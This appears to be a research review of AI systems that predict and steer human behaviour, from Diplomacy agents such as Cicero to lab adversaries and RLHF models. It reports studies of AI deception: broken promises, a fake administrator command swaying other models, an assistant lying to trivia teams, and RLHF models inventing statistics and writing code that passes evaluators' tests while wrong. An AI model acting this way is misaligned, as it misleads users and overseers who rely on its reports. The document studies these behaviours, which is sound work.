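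Diplomacy has seven players, each controlling a European power on the eve of the First World War. A player wins by controlling 18 of the map's 34 supply centres. On each turn, all the players write orders for their units and reveal them at the same time. A unit can hold its position, move, or support another unit, including another player's. Players start with only three or four units each, so they rarely get far without allies, although only one of them can win. In the full version, players negotiate privately in pairs before each turn, and nothing obliges them to keep their promises. In the "no-press" version, they can signal only through their moves.

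If nobody reaches 18 centres, a common scoring rule gives each player a score equal to the square of their number of centres divided by the sum of all players' squares. Seven equally good players would average 14.3% each.

### Self-play and conventions

Suppose two allies want to capture a territory that neither can take alone, so one has to move in while the other supports. One group of players always expects the eastern ally to move, and another group always expects the western ally to. Each convention works within its group, and no player gains by breaking it alone. But when an eastern player from the first group is allied with a western player from the second, both move, neither supports, and the attack fails.

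A self-play agent only plays with copies that share its conventions, so it has no incentive to learn the ones people use. This doesn't matter in a two-player zero-sum game, where there is nobody to cooperate with and unfamiliar play can even be an advantage. *AI Finds A Way* (Dharna, Lu and colleagues, 2026) quotes DeepMind's David Silver describing how AlphaGo Zero, a Go program that learned by self-play, rediscovered the corner sequences that people had refined over thousands of years, then replaced some of them with its own, which top players now study. A strong Go move works whether or not the opponent understands it, but a support order in Diplomacy is wasted unless the other player makes the matching move.

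Bakhtin, Wu and colleagues (2021), in *No-Press Diplomacy from Scratch*, trained an agent called DORA entirely by self-play. In a two-player version of the game, DORA averaged 78% against top human players over 26 games, after a correction for luck. But a program trained specifically to beat DORA won 90.5% of the time.

The seven-player results were very different. Bakhtin and colleagues placed one agent among six copies of another. SearchBot, an earlier program, plans ahead using networks trained on human games. The "human-started" agent used DORA's basic learning method but began from networks trained on human games.

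| Single agent | Six opponents | Single agent's score |
|---|---|---|
| DORA | SearchBot | 11.0% |
| SearchBot | DORA | 1.1% |
| DORA | DORA from a separate training run | 7.5% |
| Human-started agent | SearchBot | 36.3% |
| Human-started agent | DORA | 3.2% |

The third row is the best evidence that the problem was incompatibility rather than weakness. The same method produced both versions of DORA, yet each did badly among copies of the other. The second version scored only 3.2% among copies of the first.

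### Planning that stays close to human play

To combine strength with human conventions, Jacob, Wu and colleagues (2021), in *Modeling Strong and Human-Like Gameplay with KL-Regularized Search*, developed a planning method called piKL. It assumes that each player wants a high score but also tends to play as people usually do. Each player therefore maximises

U(π) = u(π) − λ × D(π, τ)

Here π is the player's strategy, meaning the probability of each possible set of orders, and u(π) is its expected score. The human model's predicted probabilities are τ, and D measures how far the strategy departs from them:

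D(π, τ) = the sum over all options a of π(a) × ln(π(a) / τ(a))

D is zero when the two match and grows as the player favours options that people seldom choose. The weight λ sets how much D counts. If λ is very large, the player imitates people, and if λ is zero, human play has no effect on its choices.

If the other players' strategies are fixed, a player's best strategy is to choose each option with probability proportional to τ(a) × e^(Q(a)/λ), where Q(a) is the option's expected score. The planner applies this rule to all the players repeatedly, updating its predictions each time, until the strategies settle into an equilibrium of the modified game.

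Suppose a player has three options. The first is the usual way of helping an ally. The second would work equally well if the ally expected it, but people seldom use it. The third, seizing an undefended centre, is worth more than either.

| Option | Expected score | Predicted human play | λ = 0.1 | λ = 0.02 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Usual way of helping | 0.20 | 80% | 63.6% | 3.5% |
| Unusual way of helping | 0.20 | 5% | 4.0% | 0.2% |
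| Seizing the centre | 0.30 | 15% | 32.4% | 96.3% |

Always seizing the centre has a D of ln(1/0.15), or about 1.9. With λ at 0.1, the penalty is 0.19, which reduces the option's value from 0.30 to 0.11. Copying people has no penalty and is worth 0.215. With λ at 0.02, the penalty for always seizing the centre falls to about 0.04, and the option is worth 0.26.

At both weights, the usual way of helping remains 16 times as likely as the unusual one, as in the human model. With a small λ, the player can therefore depart from human habits when it gains by doing so, but it keeps to human conventions when the alternatives are equally good.

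Jacob and colleagues found that piKL with λ at 0.1 predicted human orders in no-press Diplomacy about as well as pure imitation did, and scored 1.4 times as much against six imitators. With λ at 0.001, it scored higher and predicted human orders better than ordinary equilibrium search. DORA predicted only 29.1% of human orders.

The same idea improved predictions of human moves in chess. Maia's developers had found that adding search made its predictions worse, but Jacob and colleagues used different search settings that kept the predictions closer to Maia's original choices. This raised the accuracy of the network for 1900-rated players from 53.2% to 54.3%.

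### Diplodocus among people

Bakhtin, Wu and colleagues (2022), in *Mastering the Game of No-Press Diplomacy via Human-Regularized Reinforcement Learning and Planning*, used piKL during self-play to train an agent called Diplodocus. Diplodocus models people as differing in how closely they follow usual human play, and predicts their moves using several values of λ, from 0.0001 to 0.1. After the first turn, it chooses its own moves with λ at 0.0001, so it almost purely maximises its score.

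Two versions of Diplodocus played in a 200-game tournament with 62 people, ranging from beginners to experts. DORA and BRBot, which had learned a best response to a plain imitation of human play, also took part. Each game had six people and one agent. The people knew that one player was a program, but not which one.

| Agent | Average score among people | Rank among people and agents | Average score among programs |
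|---|---|---|---|
| Diplodocus-High | 27% | 1 | 28% |
| Diplodocus-Low | 26% | 3 | 29% |
| BRBot | 23% | 6 | 18% |
| DORA | 13% | 32 | 13% |

The ranking covers the 43 participants who played at least five games. Each agent played 50 games with people, so the standard error is 3 or 4 percentage points. DORA was clearly worse than Diplodocus, but the tournament can't show that Diplodocus was better than BRBot or the best human players. The last column comes from separate games among programs, where Diplodocus clearly outscored BRBot. But five of the eight programs used the same planning method as Diplodocus, which may have favoured it.

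Of the four agents, BRBot is the closest to a program built to exploit people. Bakhtin and colleagues attribute its lower scores partly to people making terrible moves less often than the imitation model predicts. An agent that plays a best response to that model can end up relying on blunders that never come. Diplodocus models people as noticing when a move is very bad for them.

Three experts reviewed games without knowing which agent had played. All three chose one of the Diplodocus versions as the strongest, and as the one they would most like to cooperate with. One thought BRBot succeeded mainly when its neighbours made severe mistakes. Another wrote that DORA "seems to misjudge what humans are likely to do". But the experts disagreed about Diplodocus-Low, which one called exceptional and another very weak.

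### How Cicero connected talk to moves

Meta's next agent, Cicero, played the full game, including negotiation. Bakhtin, Brown and colleagues combined a language model with a planner based on piKL (*Human-level play in the game of Diplomacy*, 2022). The planner first predicts what each player will do, given the board and the conversation so far. It then chooses Cicero's own orders and a set of orders for the player Cicero is about to message, picking those that would help Cicero most from the ones that player is reasonably likely to give.

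The language model writes a message to fit these plans. If the plan is for Cicero to move into Bulgaria with its partner's support, the message might ask for that support. The researchers trained the model on nearly 13 million messages from 40,408 human games, after automatically labelling each message with the orders it implied. Experts judged 93% of the model's messages consistent with Cicero's plan, compared with 83% for a version that wasn't given the plan.

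Filters then remove messages that are nonsensical, contradict the plan, or would lower Cicero's expected score, for example by revealing an attack. Cicero plans again whenever it sends or receives a message, and its final orders follow the latest plan.

Between August and October 2022, Cicero played 40 games against 82 people in an online league, with five minutes for negotiation each turn. Its average score was 25.8%, compared with 12.4% for its opponents. It ranked in the top 10% of participants who had played more than one game, and second among the 19 who had played at least five.

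### Tactics or influence

Cicero's results don't show whether its messages helped. Diplodocus had averaged a score of 27% without sending any, so tactics and good predictions can be enough for a score like Cicero's, although the two agents faced different players under different conditions.

*More Victories, Less Cooperation* (Wongkamjan, Gu and colleagues, 2024) reports 24 more games, each with two to four people and copies of Cicero in the remaining seats. Cicero won 20, but it held 99 of the 168 seats and would have won about 14 if every seat had had an equal chance. The copies also shared the same conventions, which may have helped them work together.

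To measure persuasion, Wongkamjan and colleagues asked people to enter their planned moves before each round of negotiation. A suggestion counted as persuasive if the recipient then made the suggested move and had not already planned to. People and Cicero both made suggestions in about 8% of their messages, but had very different success:

| Sender | Success with people | Success with Cicero |
|---|---|---|
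| People | 21.1% | 8.6% |
| Cicero | 10.9% | 7.0% |

Cicero was about half as persuasive as people were with each other. But the players in this comparison knew they were facing programs and became fairly good at identifying them. In the original league, no player seemed to realise that Cicero was a program, so it may have been more persuasive there.

Wongkamjan and colleagues also ran 180 games between copies of Cicero, three of which could send messages and four of which could not. Some groups used ordinary language, some could send only the parts about moves, and some sent random messages from old games. The best condition gained only 0.2 supply centres over random messages, well within the margin of error. By comparison, playing as France instead of Russia added 2.8 centres.

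These results make tactics the better explanation for Cicero's success. The evidence would be stronger if the experiment had removed Cicero's messages in games with people. Copies of Cicero already make similar predictions about one another, so they probably have less to gain from talking.

### Whether Cicero deceived people

Bakhtin and colleagues described Cicero as "largely honest and helpful" to the players it talked to. The Washington Post, as quoted by Wongkamjan and colleagues, called it "adept at negotiation and trickery". In the 24 later games, people marked 14.4% of Cicero's messages to them as lies, compared with 7.1% of messages from other people.

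People's suspicions are weak evidence, though. In 2,276 messages between people, senders admitted to 45 lies (roughly 2% of messages), and recipients correctly identified only five. People admitted to 273 lies in their messages to Cicero (roughly 5%), so they lied to the program more often than to one another.

Wongkamjan and colleagues therefore also looked for broken commitments, where a player agreed to a move and then didn't make it. They found one in 0.76% of Cicero's messages to people and 1.5% of people's messages to each other. About half of the cases their software flagged were false alarms, so the difference is uncertain.

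Cicero's design makes a deliberate lie about the current turn unlikely, because each message starts from the orders it intends to give. But it can still mislead people by changing its plan after making a promise and not mentioning the change, and its filters help it conceal attacks. Its plans for later turns come from a model that imitates people rather than the planner that chooses its moves, so Cicero could promise a long alliance without having worked out whether it would be worth keeping.

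The measure of broken commitments would miss many promises of this kind, because it compares specific moves with the orders for the same turn and can't detect a broken alliance. The low rate is reasonable evidence that Cicero usually did what it had just agreed to do, but much weaker evidence that people could rely on its longer-term promises.

### Language models as players

More recent agents rely on language models for strategy as well as conversation. *DipLLM* (2025) describes a language model trained to approximate equilibrium play in the no-press version. The model outperformed Cicero using 1.5% as much training data, but this was a contest between programs and doesn't show how well the model would play in games with people.

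Duffy, Paech and colleagues (2025), in *Democratizing Diplomacy*, had general-purpose language models play the full game without special training. Each model played as France against six copies of a small model, Devstral-Small. Larger models generally did better. OpenAI's o3 scored highest, 0.65 points ahead of Kimi-K2 on a scale where most models scored between 30 and 41. Without negotiation, o3's lead over Kimi-K2 grew to 3.1 points. Duffy and colleagues suggest that o3's good relationships had made it reluctant to take territory from allies.

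They also used another language model to judge whether four of the models kept their promises. The average rate of broken promises ranged from 35% for Gemini 2.5 Flash to 51% for Kimi-K2. The models broke promises of support or joint attacks much more often than promises to stay out of each other's way.

These rates aren't comparable with Cicero's, which are shares of all messages rather than of promises. Not every broken promise involves deception, either. The judge counted failures to act as broken promises, and between 6% and 14% of the models' orders were invalid, so some promises may have been broken because the model couldn't write a valid order.

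In a separate experiment, Duffy and colleagues set up a game in which every other player considered Turkey an enemy, then told the model playing Turkey to improve its relationships. The other players were all copies of Mistral-Small. Lies and apologies worked better than appeals to reason, empathy or fairness. A fake administrator's command to obey Turkey succeeded 31% of the time, compared with 11% for lies, and produced much larger changes in allegiance.

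The fake command exploited a weakness of language models, which are trained to follow instructions. Few people would fall for it, so its success is little evidence of how persuasive a model would be with people. This makes it a useful contrast to capabilities that target human weaknesses.

*Measuring Fine-Grained Negotiation Tactics of Humans and LLMs in Diplomacy* (Li, Ng and colleagues, 2025) studied games between people, using a language model to label messages with eight tactics, including reasoning, compliments, apologies and building rapport. For every tactic, players who used it more tended to gain more supply centres, with correlations from 0.13 for sharing personal thoughts to 0.24 for discussing moves. But successful players may have more to discuss and more people who want to talk to them. The study also found that language models use a different mix of tactics from people, and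 that training on human messages brings their mix closer to that of people.

If flattery or apologies cause people to give up more than they should, a model trained on human messages could learn to use them that way. The correlations can't show that flattery or apologies have this effect, because a compliment might also help two players form an alliance that benefits both.

### Adapting to people and exploiting them

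Like Antimaia, the chess program that set traps for Maia, Diplodocus and Cicero predict how people will behave and choose the moves that score best against that prediction. Antimaia gains when its opponent makes a mistake, but Diplodocus can also gain by correctly predicting choices that aren't mistakes, such as which ally will move and which will support.

The evidence suggests that this second use mattered more in Diplomacy. DORA was superb at the two-player version but only about average against people in the full game, so general strength wasn't enough. BRBot, which relied more on human errors, did no better than Diplodocus and perhaps somewhat worse. The agents probably also took advantage of mistakes, as any strong player would, and one expert noticed Diplodocus-High doing so. But nobody has measured how much this contributed to their success.

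Testing the agents against non-human opponents wouldn't show whether their advantage over people comes from cooperation or from exploiting errors. The human-started agent scored 36.3% among six SearchBots and 3.2% among six DORAs. The lower score may reflect the loss of a human-targeted capability, or the agent may have been using conventions that DORA didn't share. A better test would use opponents that follow human conventions but make fewer mistakes than people. An advantage based on cooperation should survive against them, while one based on exploiting errors should shrink.

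The results of an agent's allies would also help show whether it cooperates well or mainly exploits trust. If an agent averages 27%, the other six players average about 12.2%. People should do better with an agent that is good at cooperating than with an equally strong human ally, and worse if the agent mainly exploits their trust. Random assignment would be important because an agent might otherwise choose allies who were already doing well.

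The effect of messages has to be tested separately. The same agent could play people with its messages switched on in some games and off in others, without anyone knowing which player was the program. Any improvement would show that talking helped, but a convincing lie can work on any human or machine that lacks the relevant information. To show that the messages exploited a human blind spot, researchers would have to find that people kept accepting bad proposals even when they had enough information to reject them, and that programs with the same information did not.

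## Laboratory adversaries trained on records of human choices

The Diplomacy agents seem to have used their predictions of people mostly to cooperate. In *Adversarial vulnerabilities of human decision-making*, Dezfouli, Nock and Dayan (2020) used similar predictions to build programs, called adversaries, that steer people's choices. The tasks were so simple that the adversaries had little to be good at except influencing the person.

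Researchers built and tested each adversary in three steps. First, people did the task under ordinary conditions, and the researchers trained a recurrent neural network to predict their choices. This kind of network keeps a running summary of earlier events, here the person's past choices and their results. Next, the researchers trained the adversary against this network by reinforcement learning, a form of trial and error in which a program learns to repeat whatever earns a reward. The adversary received a reward whenever the network behaved as the researchers wanted people to behave. Finally, they used the adversary on new people.

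Practising on people from the start would have taken far too long, since training ran to hundreds of thousands of steps.

### Two options that pay equally often

In the first task, people chose between two squares 100 times. A smiling or sad face after each choice showed whether they had won a cent. Before each choice, the adversary decided whether each square would pay. It had to assign exactly 25 rewards to each square over the 100 choices, and its goal was to make people choose one square, the target, as often as possible.

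The network learned from 484 people who had done the task without an adversary. Dezfouli and colleagues then tested the adversary on 157 new people from Amazon Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace for small paid jobs. These participants chose the target 70% of the time, compared with the 50% one might expect from equal rewards.

In simulations, the network chose the target 76.4% of the time. About three quarters of the adversary's advantage over 50% therefore carried over to real people, so the adversary had not mainly learned to exploit quirks of the network. The remaining gap may reflect differences between the two groups of people. The network had also learned only from ordinary sessions, so its predictions may have been worse in the unusual situations the adversary created.

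In simulated sessions, the adversary often began by rewarding the target several times in a row. Once the chooser was likely to keep choosing it, the adversary assigned the other square's rewards to trials where the chooser would probably not see them. It then rewarded the target only some of the time, to save rewards for later, and did so more often for a while if the chooser chose the other square.

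The adversary used another method against choosers who tended to try the other square once and then return to the target. It left the first try unrewarded, then placed a reward on the other square for the next turn, when the chooser had probably gone back to the target.

As a simplified example of why hiding rewards is so effective, suppose someone chooses the target 90% of the time in half the trials and 50% of the time in the other half, averaging 70%. The adversary places all the rewards for both squares in the 90% half.

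| | Target | Other square |
|---|---|---|
| Times chosen | 70 | 30 |
| Rewards placed | 25 | 25 |
| Rewards found, on average | 22.5 | 2.5 |
| Share of choices that paid | 32% | 8% |

The target seems to give rewards almost four times as often as the other square, although each gives a reward in exactly a quarter of the trials. This person wins 25 rewards, the same as someone choosing at random would win on average, so steering people's choices doesn't necessarily reduce their rewards. Choosing at random is also a complete defence here, as it is in rock-paper-scissors.

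### Swapping the targets

Dezfouli and colleagues also trained an adversary to steer Q-learning, a simple algorithm that estimates how well each option pays and tends to choose the better one. They used 1,000 simulated Q-learners in place of people and trained a second network to predict their choices. As a transfer test, they then tried each adversary on the kind of learner the other had been trained to steer. The table shows the share of choices that went to the target square.

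| | Network imitating people | Network imitating Q-learning |
|---|---|---|
| Adversary made for people | 76.4% | 55.2% |
| Adversary made for Q-learning | 58.1% | 73.8% |

The adversary built to target people kept only about a fifth of its advantage over 50% when it faced the imitation of Q-learning. The adversary built to target Q-learning kept about a third of its advantage when it faced the imitation of people. Most of what each adversary learned was therefore specific to its target.

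Their tactics differed too. In the first half of the session, the adversary made for Q-learning placed only a few rewards on the target and none on the other square. This was enough to keep the algorithm choosing the target 70 to 80% of the time. Towards the end, the adversary used up the other square's rewards while rewarding the target more often.

Of the cases so far, this comes closest to directly measuring a human-targeted capability, but the supplement by Dezfouli and colleagues shows that both swapped adversaries faced networks, not people. The Q-learning adversary reached 73.4% against the actual algorithm, close to its result against the network imitating that algorithm, so the networks were probably reasonable substitutes.

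Q-learning has weaknesses too, as its adversary's success shows. The swap is evidence that people and this algorithm are vulnerable to different tactics, but it doesn't show how either adversary would do against a more sophisticated chooser that suspected someone was manipulating the rewards.

### Provoking mistakes and building trust

The second task tested people's ability to hold back a response. They had to press the space bar when they saw one shape, such as an orange circle, and do nothing when they saw another, such as a blue triangle. Of the 350 trials, 90% called for a press. The adversary could change only the order of the shapes, and it received no information about the person's responses.

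The 139 people who faced the adversary averaged 11.7 errors, compared with 9.5 for people who saw the shapes in random order. The analysis left out anyone who made 32 or more errors. The adversary put more of the rare shapes towards the end, when people in the earlier data were more likely to press by mistake. It still spread them out, probably because people can stay alert for a short burst.

An increase of about two errors is small, but its source is fairly clear. A basic program that recognised the shapes would make no errors whatever order they appeared in, so the adversary's gain depended entirely on human lapses.

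The third task was a ten-round trust game. In each round, a person received 20 units and could invest any amount with the adversary. The experimenters tripled the investment, and the adversary chose to return 0, 25, 50, 75 or 100% of the tripled sum. The network had learned from 232 people whose partner repaid them at random.

One version of the adversary was trained to earn as much as possible. It began with high repayments to build trust, then cut them sharply and returned nothing in the last round. If a person invested very little early, it sometimes repaid 75% to encourage a larger investment. Against 209 people, it earned significantly more than the partner that repaid at random.

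Another version played against 155 people and tried to make both sides' total earnings equal. For example, if a person invested 10 units, the adversary received 30 and returned about a third, leaving each side with about 20. The gap in earnings was smaller than with either the greedy adversary or random repayment. A model of human behaviour can therefore help a program treat people fairly as well as exploit them.

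The greedy adversary's success is also harder to attribute to a human blind spot than the extra errors in the second task, because investing with a fair partner is reasonable. If a person invests all 20 units and receives half of the resulting 60, both sides end the round with 30, whereas a person who invests nothing keeps only 20. In the early rounds, generous repayments could come from a fair partner or a greedy one, so a careful program might also have trusted the greedy partner for a while.

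### The choice engineering competition

The task with two squares came from a competition that Dan and Loewenstein (2019) announced in *From choice architecture to choice engineering*. They wanted to know whether quantitative models of choice could steer people better than psychological principles. Teams could enter a fixed schedule of rewards, a program that adapted to each person's choices, or both.

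A team could apply the psychological principle that first impressions count by putting all the target's rewards at the start and the other option's at the end. A team with a quantitative model could instead search the roughly 6 × 10^46 possible fixed schedules for one that the model predicted would work well.

Before the competition, Dan and Loewenstein tried both approaches on simulated Q-learners. The schedule based on first impressions drew 55% of choices to the target. A fixed schedule designed for Q-learning drew 64%, but one designed for a different model of choice drew only 53%. The gap was larger for programs that adapted to earlier choices, which drew 70% with the right model and 52% with the wrong one. Both methods did worse with the wrong model than the schedule based on first impressions, so a precise model can be less effective than a rule of thumb if it doesn't match the chooser.

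The competition tested the entries on 3,521 people. The two best were nearly identical programs from one team, and together they averaged 69.8%. Shani-Narkiss, Eitam and Amsalem (2025) describe the method, RaCaS ("Regularity as Carrot and Stick"), in *Using an algorithmic approach to shape human decision-making through attraction to patterns*.

RaCaS rewarded the target in a predictable pattern. At first, every second choice of the target earned a reward, then every third, then every fourth, then every fifth. Rewards became more frequent again near the end. If a person tried the other option, RaCaS paused the pattern until they settled on the target again. It assigned the other option's rewards to trials when the target would also be rewarded, or to the final trials.

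According to *Behind RaCaS*, the idea came from testing the team's fixed schedules on colleagues, who kept saying they had worked out the logic. The team concluded that people might be drawn to the feeling of understanding a pattern as well as to the rewards.

The winning team, Shani-Narkiss and colleagues, present RaCaS as evidence that a qualitative understanding of people is valuable. But the organisers, Dan, Plonsky and Loewenstein, conclude in *Behavior engineering using quantitative reinforcement learning models* (2025) that choice engineering, their term for using quantitative models, was the most successful approach.

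The two conclusions may refer to different parts of the competition. RaCaS competed among the adaptive programs, while an earlier preprint from the organisers covered the fixed schedules. The RaCaS team's best fixed schedule also relied on psychological principles. It drew about 64% of choices to the target, not significantly less than that track's winner, so if a quantitative model won the track, its lead over good intuition was small.

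The adversary that Dezfouli and colleagues trained reached 70% on the same task, almost exactly matching RaCaS, although with different participants. It required a trained model of human choice, while RaCaS required a good guess about what people like. So a system may target human weaknesses even if its design doesn't include a model of humans.

RaCaS's success doesn't prove that people were attracted to the pattern itself, because the program also hid the other option's rewards, which made the target seem more rewarding. A version that hid them equally well but rewarded the target irregularly would help separate the two effects. Shani-Narkiss and colleagues acknowledge that they can't tell whether people valued predictability, a sense of control or something else.

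Being steered by RaCaS cost people little. They won about 25 rewards on average, the same as they would have won by choosing at random. Those who divided their choices fairly evenly between the options won 28, compared with 24.6 for the rest, a difference of three to four cents.

### Beating people at a game with no skill

Penny-matching involves almost no skill. In the version that Tian, Li and colleagues (2019) used in *Beating humans in a penny-matching game by leveraging cognitive hierarchy theory*, a program hides treasure on the left or right, and a person wins the round by digging on the same side. As in rock-paper-scissors, the only way to come out ahead on average is to predict the opponent.

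The program models people as reasoning a certain number of steps ahead. A person might dig where the treasure was last time, or they might switch sides because they expect the program to avoid the side where they last dug. The program estimates which kind of reasoning the person is using and how it changes after wins and losses.

Each of 30 volunteers played 150 rounds against this program and 150 against one that chose at random, without knowing that the two differed. The predictive program beat 27 of them, and its average lead grew throughout the session. The random program's average lead stayed close to zero. Because the same people played both, the comparison isolates the gain from predicting them. That gain is harder to isolate in chess or poker, where a strong program also wins by playing well.

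*Winning Without Observing Payoffs* (Blum and Dutz, 2024) further separated exploitation from skill by proving that a player can beat some biased opponents in nearly every round without knowing the rules of the game or ever seeing who won. The theorems cover repeated games like rock-paper-scissors, in which both players have the same options and each option beats at least one other and loses to at least one. The opponent knows the rules but follows a fixed, biased strategy.

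Suppose the opponent always plays whatever would have beaten the other player's last throw. The uninformed player throws rock, paper and scissors in turn, and the opponent responds one round later with paper, scissors and rock in turn. From these responses, the player learns what beats what. After throwing rock again in the fourth round, the player knows that the opponent will play paper next and that scissors beats it. From the fifth round on, the player wins every time.

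Blum and Dutz found similar methods for other biases. One opponent commits the gambler's fallacy, expecting the other player's least-used option to come next. In a game with three options, the uninformed player beats this opponent in every round from the ninth onward.

The method works because the opponent's choices reveal the rules. It fails against someone who always throws rock, whose choices never reveal what beats rock. The theorems also require the opponent's choices to follow exactly from the history of the game. Real people are less consistent, and the rock-paper-scissors players that Arai and colleagues studied switched abruptly between habits. The theorems therefore prove that exploitation can require almost no competence at the game, but they provide little evidence of how often it would work on people.

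### Beyond cents and coloured squares

These tasks are useful because researchers control the rewards. The two squares gave rewards equally often, so the adversary must have created the preference for one of them through timing, whereas shoppers might prefer a product because it is better. Researchers can also replay the adversary's decisions, replace the person with a program and repeat the task with thousands of people.

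The adversary had unusual power because it set the payoff for every choice and people had no other source of information. They had little reason to suspect manipulation and little to gain from being careful, since each choice was worth at most a cent. Each session was also short, so people had little time to learn how the adversary worked.

Attempts to influence people in ordinary life have had much smaller effects. Shani-Narkiss and colleagues report an effect size of 1.16 for RaCaS, meaning the average shift was somewhat larger than the typical spread between people. They also cite a combined analysis of studies on nudges, which are subtle changes in how someone presents a choice. After correcting for journals' tendency to publish successes, that analysis estimated an average effect of 0.04. The studies measured different things, so the figures aren't directly comparable, but the gap is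 a good reason not to expect a 70% success rate outside the laboratory.

Some experiments have used more realistic decisions. Li and Yin (2024), in *Utilizing Human Behavior Modeling to Manipulate Explanations in AI-Assisted Decision Making*, asked people to make judgments such as whether a defendant would commit another crime or whether someone earned more than $50,000 a year. Each person received an AI recommendation and an explanation showing how much each fact had supposedly counted towards that recommendation.

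Li and Yin trained a network to predict how people would respond to different explanations of a recommendation. They then adjusted the explanations, but not the recommendations, to push people towards particular decisions. The adjusted explanations still had to support the recommendations overall.

In one experiment, the goal was to make people's decisions unfair to a particular group, such as women in the income task or Black defendants in the crime task. Decisions became significantly less fair on at least one measure in three of the four tasks, with weaker evidence of an effect in the fourth. In another experiment, the goal was to help people accept good recommendations and reject bad ones, and their accuracy improved in three of the four tasks.

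People generally rated the adjusted explanations just as useful and transparent as standard ones. But each person saw only one kind, so they had nothing to compare it with. Li and Yin also didn't test explanations altered to the same extent without a human model, so it's hard to tell how much the model contributed.

*When AI Persuades* (2026) found that people's trust in each task depended mainly on the current explanation and carried over little from earlier tasks. If that holds more widely, a misleading explanation could work without the system first building trust.

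An adviser's record mattered more in *Learning to Lie* (Musaffar, Gokhale and colleagues, 2025), which tested an AI assistant that deliberately misled teams. Twenty-five teams of three students answered 25 rounds of trivia questions. In each round, they discussed their answers, then divided points among themselves and the assistant according to whom they trusted. Each team scored the points it had given to those who answered correctly.

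For the first ten rounds, the assistant was right 75% of the time. After that, it chose when to lie by weighing the immediate damage to the team's score against the loss of trust. When it lied, it gave the same wrong answer as the team member who had been most accurate so far.

One version predicted trust with a simple formula using the assistant's past successes and failures. The other used a neural network trained on data about how people divided their points. The network version lowered scores significantly compared with the first ten rounds, and significantly more than the formula version, whose own effect could have been due to chance. The comparison between versions is the better evidence that an accurate human model helped, because no team had an honest assistant throughout, and some of the drop from the first ten rounds could have had other causes, such as tiredness.

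The teams came to trust the assistant less, but only after it had done most of its damage. They also learned the correct answer after every round, which people acting on advice outside the laboratory often don't.

Musaffar and colleagues then gave the records of these games to four language models and asked them to divide the points. All four scored significantly worse in the rounds with the attack. The models saw the answers and the team's discussion but not the questions, so they may have picked up some of the students' mistakes. Even so, the result suggests that the attack doesn't depend on a weakness found only in people, and that it may work on any person or model that has to judge an adviser by its record and can't check the answer.

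## Language models trained on human approval

The laboratory adversaries learned to steer a network that imitated people, and then steered real people. Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) has a similar structure. People rate a language model's outputs, a second network learns to predict their ratings, and the language model learns to produce outputs that the second network scores highly.

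### Correctness, ratings and reward

*Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (Wen, Zhong and colleagues, 2024) distinguishes three quantities. True correctness is whether an answer is right, as judged by experts without a time limit or by a full set of tests. Human ratings are the judgments of ordinary evaluators, who may have only a few minutes. The learned reward is used in place of those ratings during training because a model produces far more outputs than people could rate.

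Training raises the learned reward, but human ratings and correctness may not rise with it. If only the learned reward rises, the model is exploiting a quirk of the network that computes the reward, and developers can usually discover this by reading some of the outputs. If human ratings also rise but correctness doesn't, reading the outputs may not help, because developers can make the same mistakes as the evaluators.

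### A test with human evaluators

Wen and colleagues measured correctness and human ratings before and after RLHF, using two small models with 7 billion parameters each. One model answered questions about passages of roughly 5,000 tokens (words or pieces of words) by choosing between two answers and arguing for its choice. The other wrote programs for problems with an average of 34 tests each.

The reading model was trained with either a task-specific reward or a general one. The task-specific reward came from people's judgements of similar answers and arguments, and the general reward came from votes on Chatbot Arena, a website where users compare replies from two models.

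Wen and colleagues had too few human ratings of programs to train a reward network, so they first studied how evaluators worked. The evaluators wrote an average of 2.4 simple tests per program, so the reward depended only on whether a program passed the two simplest tests for its problem. This reward correlated with human ratings at 0.59. Two people's ratings correlated at 0.63, and true correctness correlated with human ratings at 0.49.

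Thirty-five experienced readers and ten students with programming experience then judged outputs for 250 questions per task, without knowing which version of the model had produced each output. The readers had 3 minutes per question and could consult the passage. The students had 10 minutes and could run their own tests. Both groups earned more for correct judgements.

| Task and reward | Change in approval | Evaluators' error rate, before and after | False positive rate, before and after |
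|---|---|---|---|
| Reading, task-specific reward | +6.0 points | 42.9%, 58.5% | 41.0%, 65.1% |
| Reading, general reward | +9.4 points | 40.8%, 48.2% | 46.7%, 70.2% |
| Programming, two simple tests | +14.3 points | 31.3%, 45.7% | 29.6%, 47.9% |

Correctness barely improved in any of the three conditions. The false positive rate is the share of wrong outputs that evaluators accepted as correct. Wen and colleagues calculated it only for questions that both versions of the model got wrong. With the task-specific reward, evaluators were wrong 58.5% of the time, which is worse than random guessing.

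Between 71% and 90% of evaluators, depending on the condition, made more errors after the model was trained, so a few gullible or careless evaluators can't explain the results. Readers used the full three minutes with both versions of the model, and programmers spent slightly longer on the trained model's programs and wrote slightly more tests for them.

Wen and colleagues also trained models with a reward for actual correctness and had people judge a subset of 160 questions. Correctness rose, approval rose only slightly or fell, and the false positive rate increased much less than with the imperfect rewards. The reading model's arguments were generally unconvincing, since its training hadn't rewarded it for improving them. This comparison is good evidence that the models learned to mislead people from the imperfect rewards rather than from reinforcement learning in general.

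### Invented evidence and simple tests

The reading model invented evidence both before and after RLHF, but its inventions became more convincing. In one case, it supported a wrong answer with made-up statistics, and the evaluator cited them as a reason to agree. RLHF also made the model's arguments more consistent and their logical errors harder to spot. Before RLHF, an argument sometimes began by supporting one answer and ended by supporting the other.

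The programming model learned to write programs that were wrong but passed every test an evaluator wrote, usually three to five per program. One of these programs passed only 26.8% of the full set of tests, while the untrained model's program for the same problem passed 58.3% but failed the evaluator's first test. The trained model's wrong programs were also harder to read, with fewer functions and more complicated logic, but they contained fewer of the obvious errors that evaluators looked for first, such as reading past the end of a list.

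Invented statistics could mislead any evaluator, human or machine, that didn't check them against the passage. The programs are a clearer case of targeting a human blind spot, because they exploited people's habit of writing a few simple tests. But Wen and colleagues had built this habit into the reward, so the model did not have to discover it, although it did have to pass tests it had never seen.

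### How much the design mattered

Chandna, Fluri and Carroll, in *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?*, examined the code and found serious problems with the reading experiments. The training software cut each passage to a few hundred tokens, which removed the information needed to answer 86 to 88% of the questions. The reward network received none of the passage. The model therefore had little chance to learn to answer correctly, and the reward network lacked the text needed to check its answers, but the model could still learn to sound right. When Chandna and colleagues repeated the training, their models answered with the same letter about 98% of the time.

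They then gave both networks the full passage, switched to a newer model, Llama 3.1, and had it reason before answering. With the general reward, accuracy rose from 49% to 72%, whereas it had stayed around 50% in the original experiment. When they shortened the passages again but kept the other changes, accuracy stayed close to chance, but the original pattern of rising reward and falling accuracy did not return. The original result may therefore have depended on the older model or its instructions as well as the missing text.

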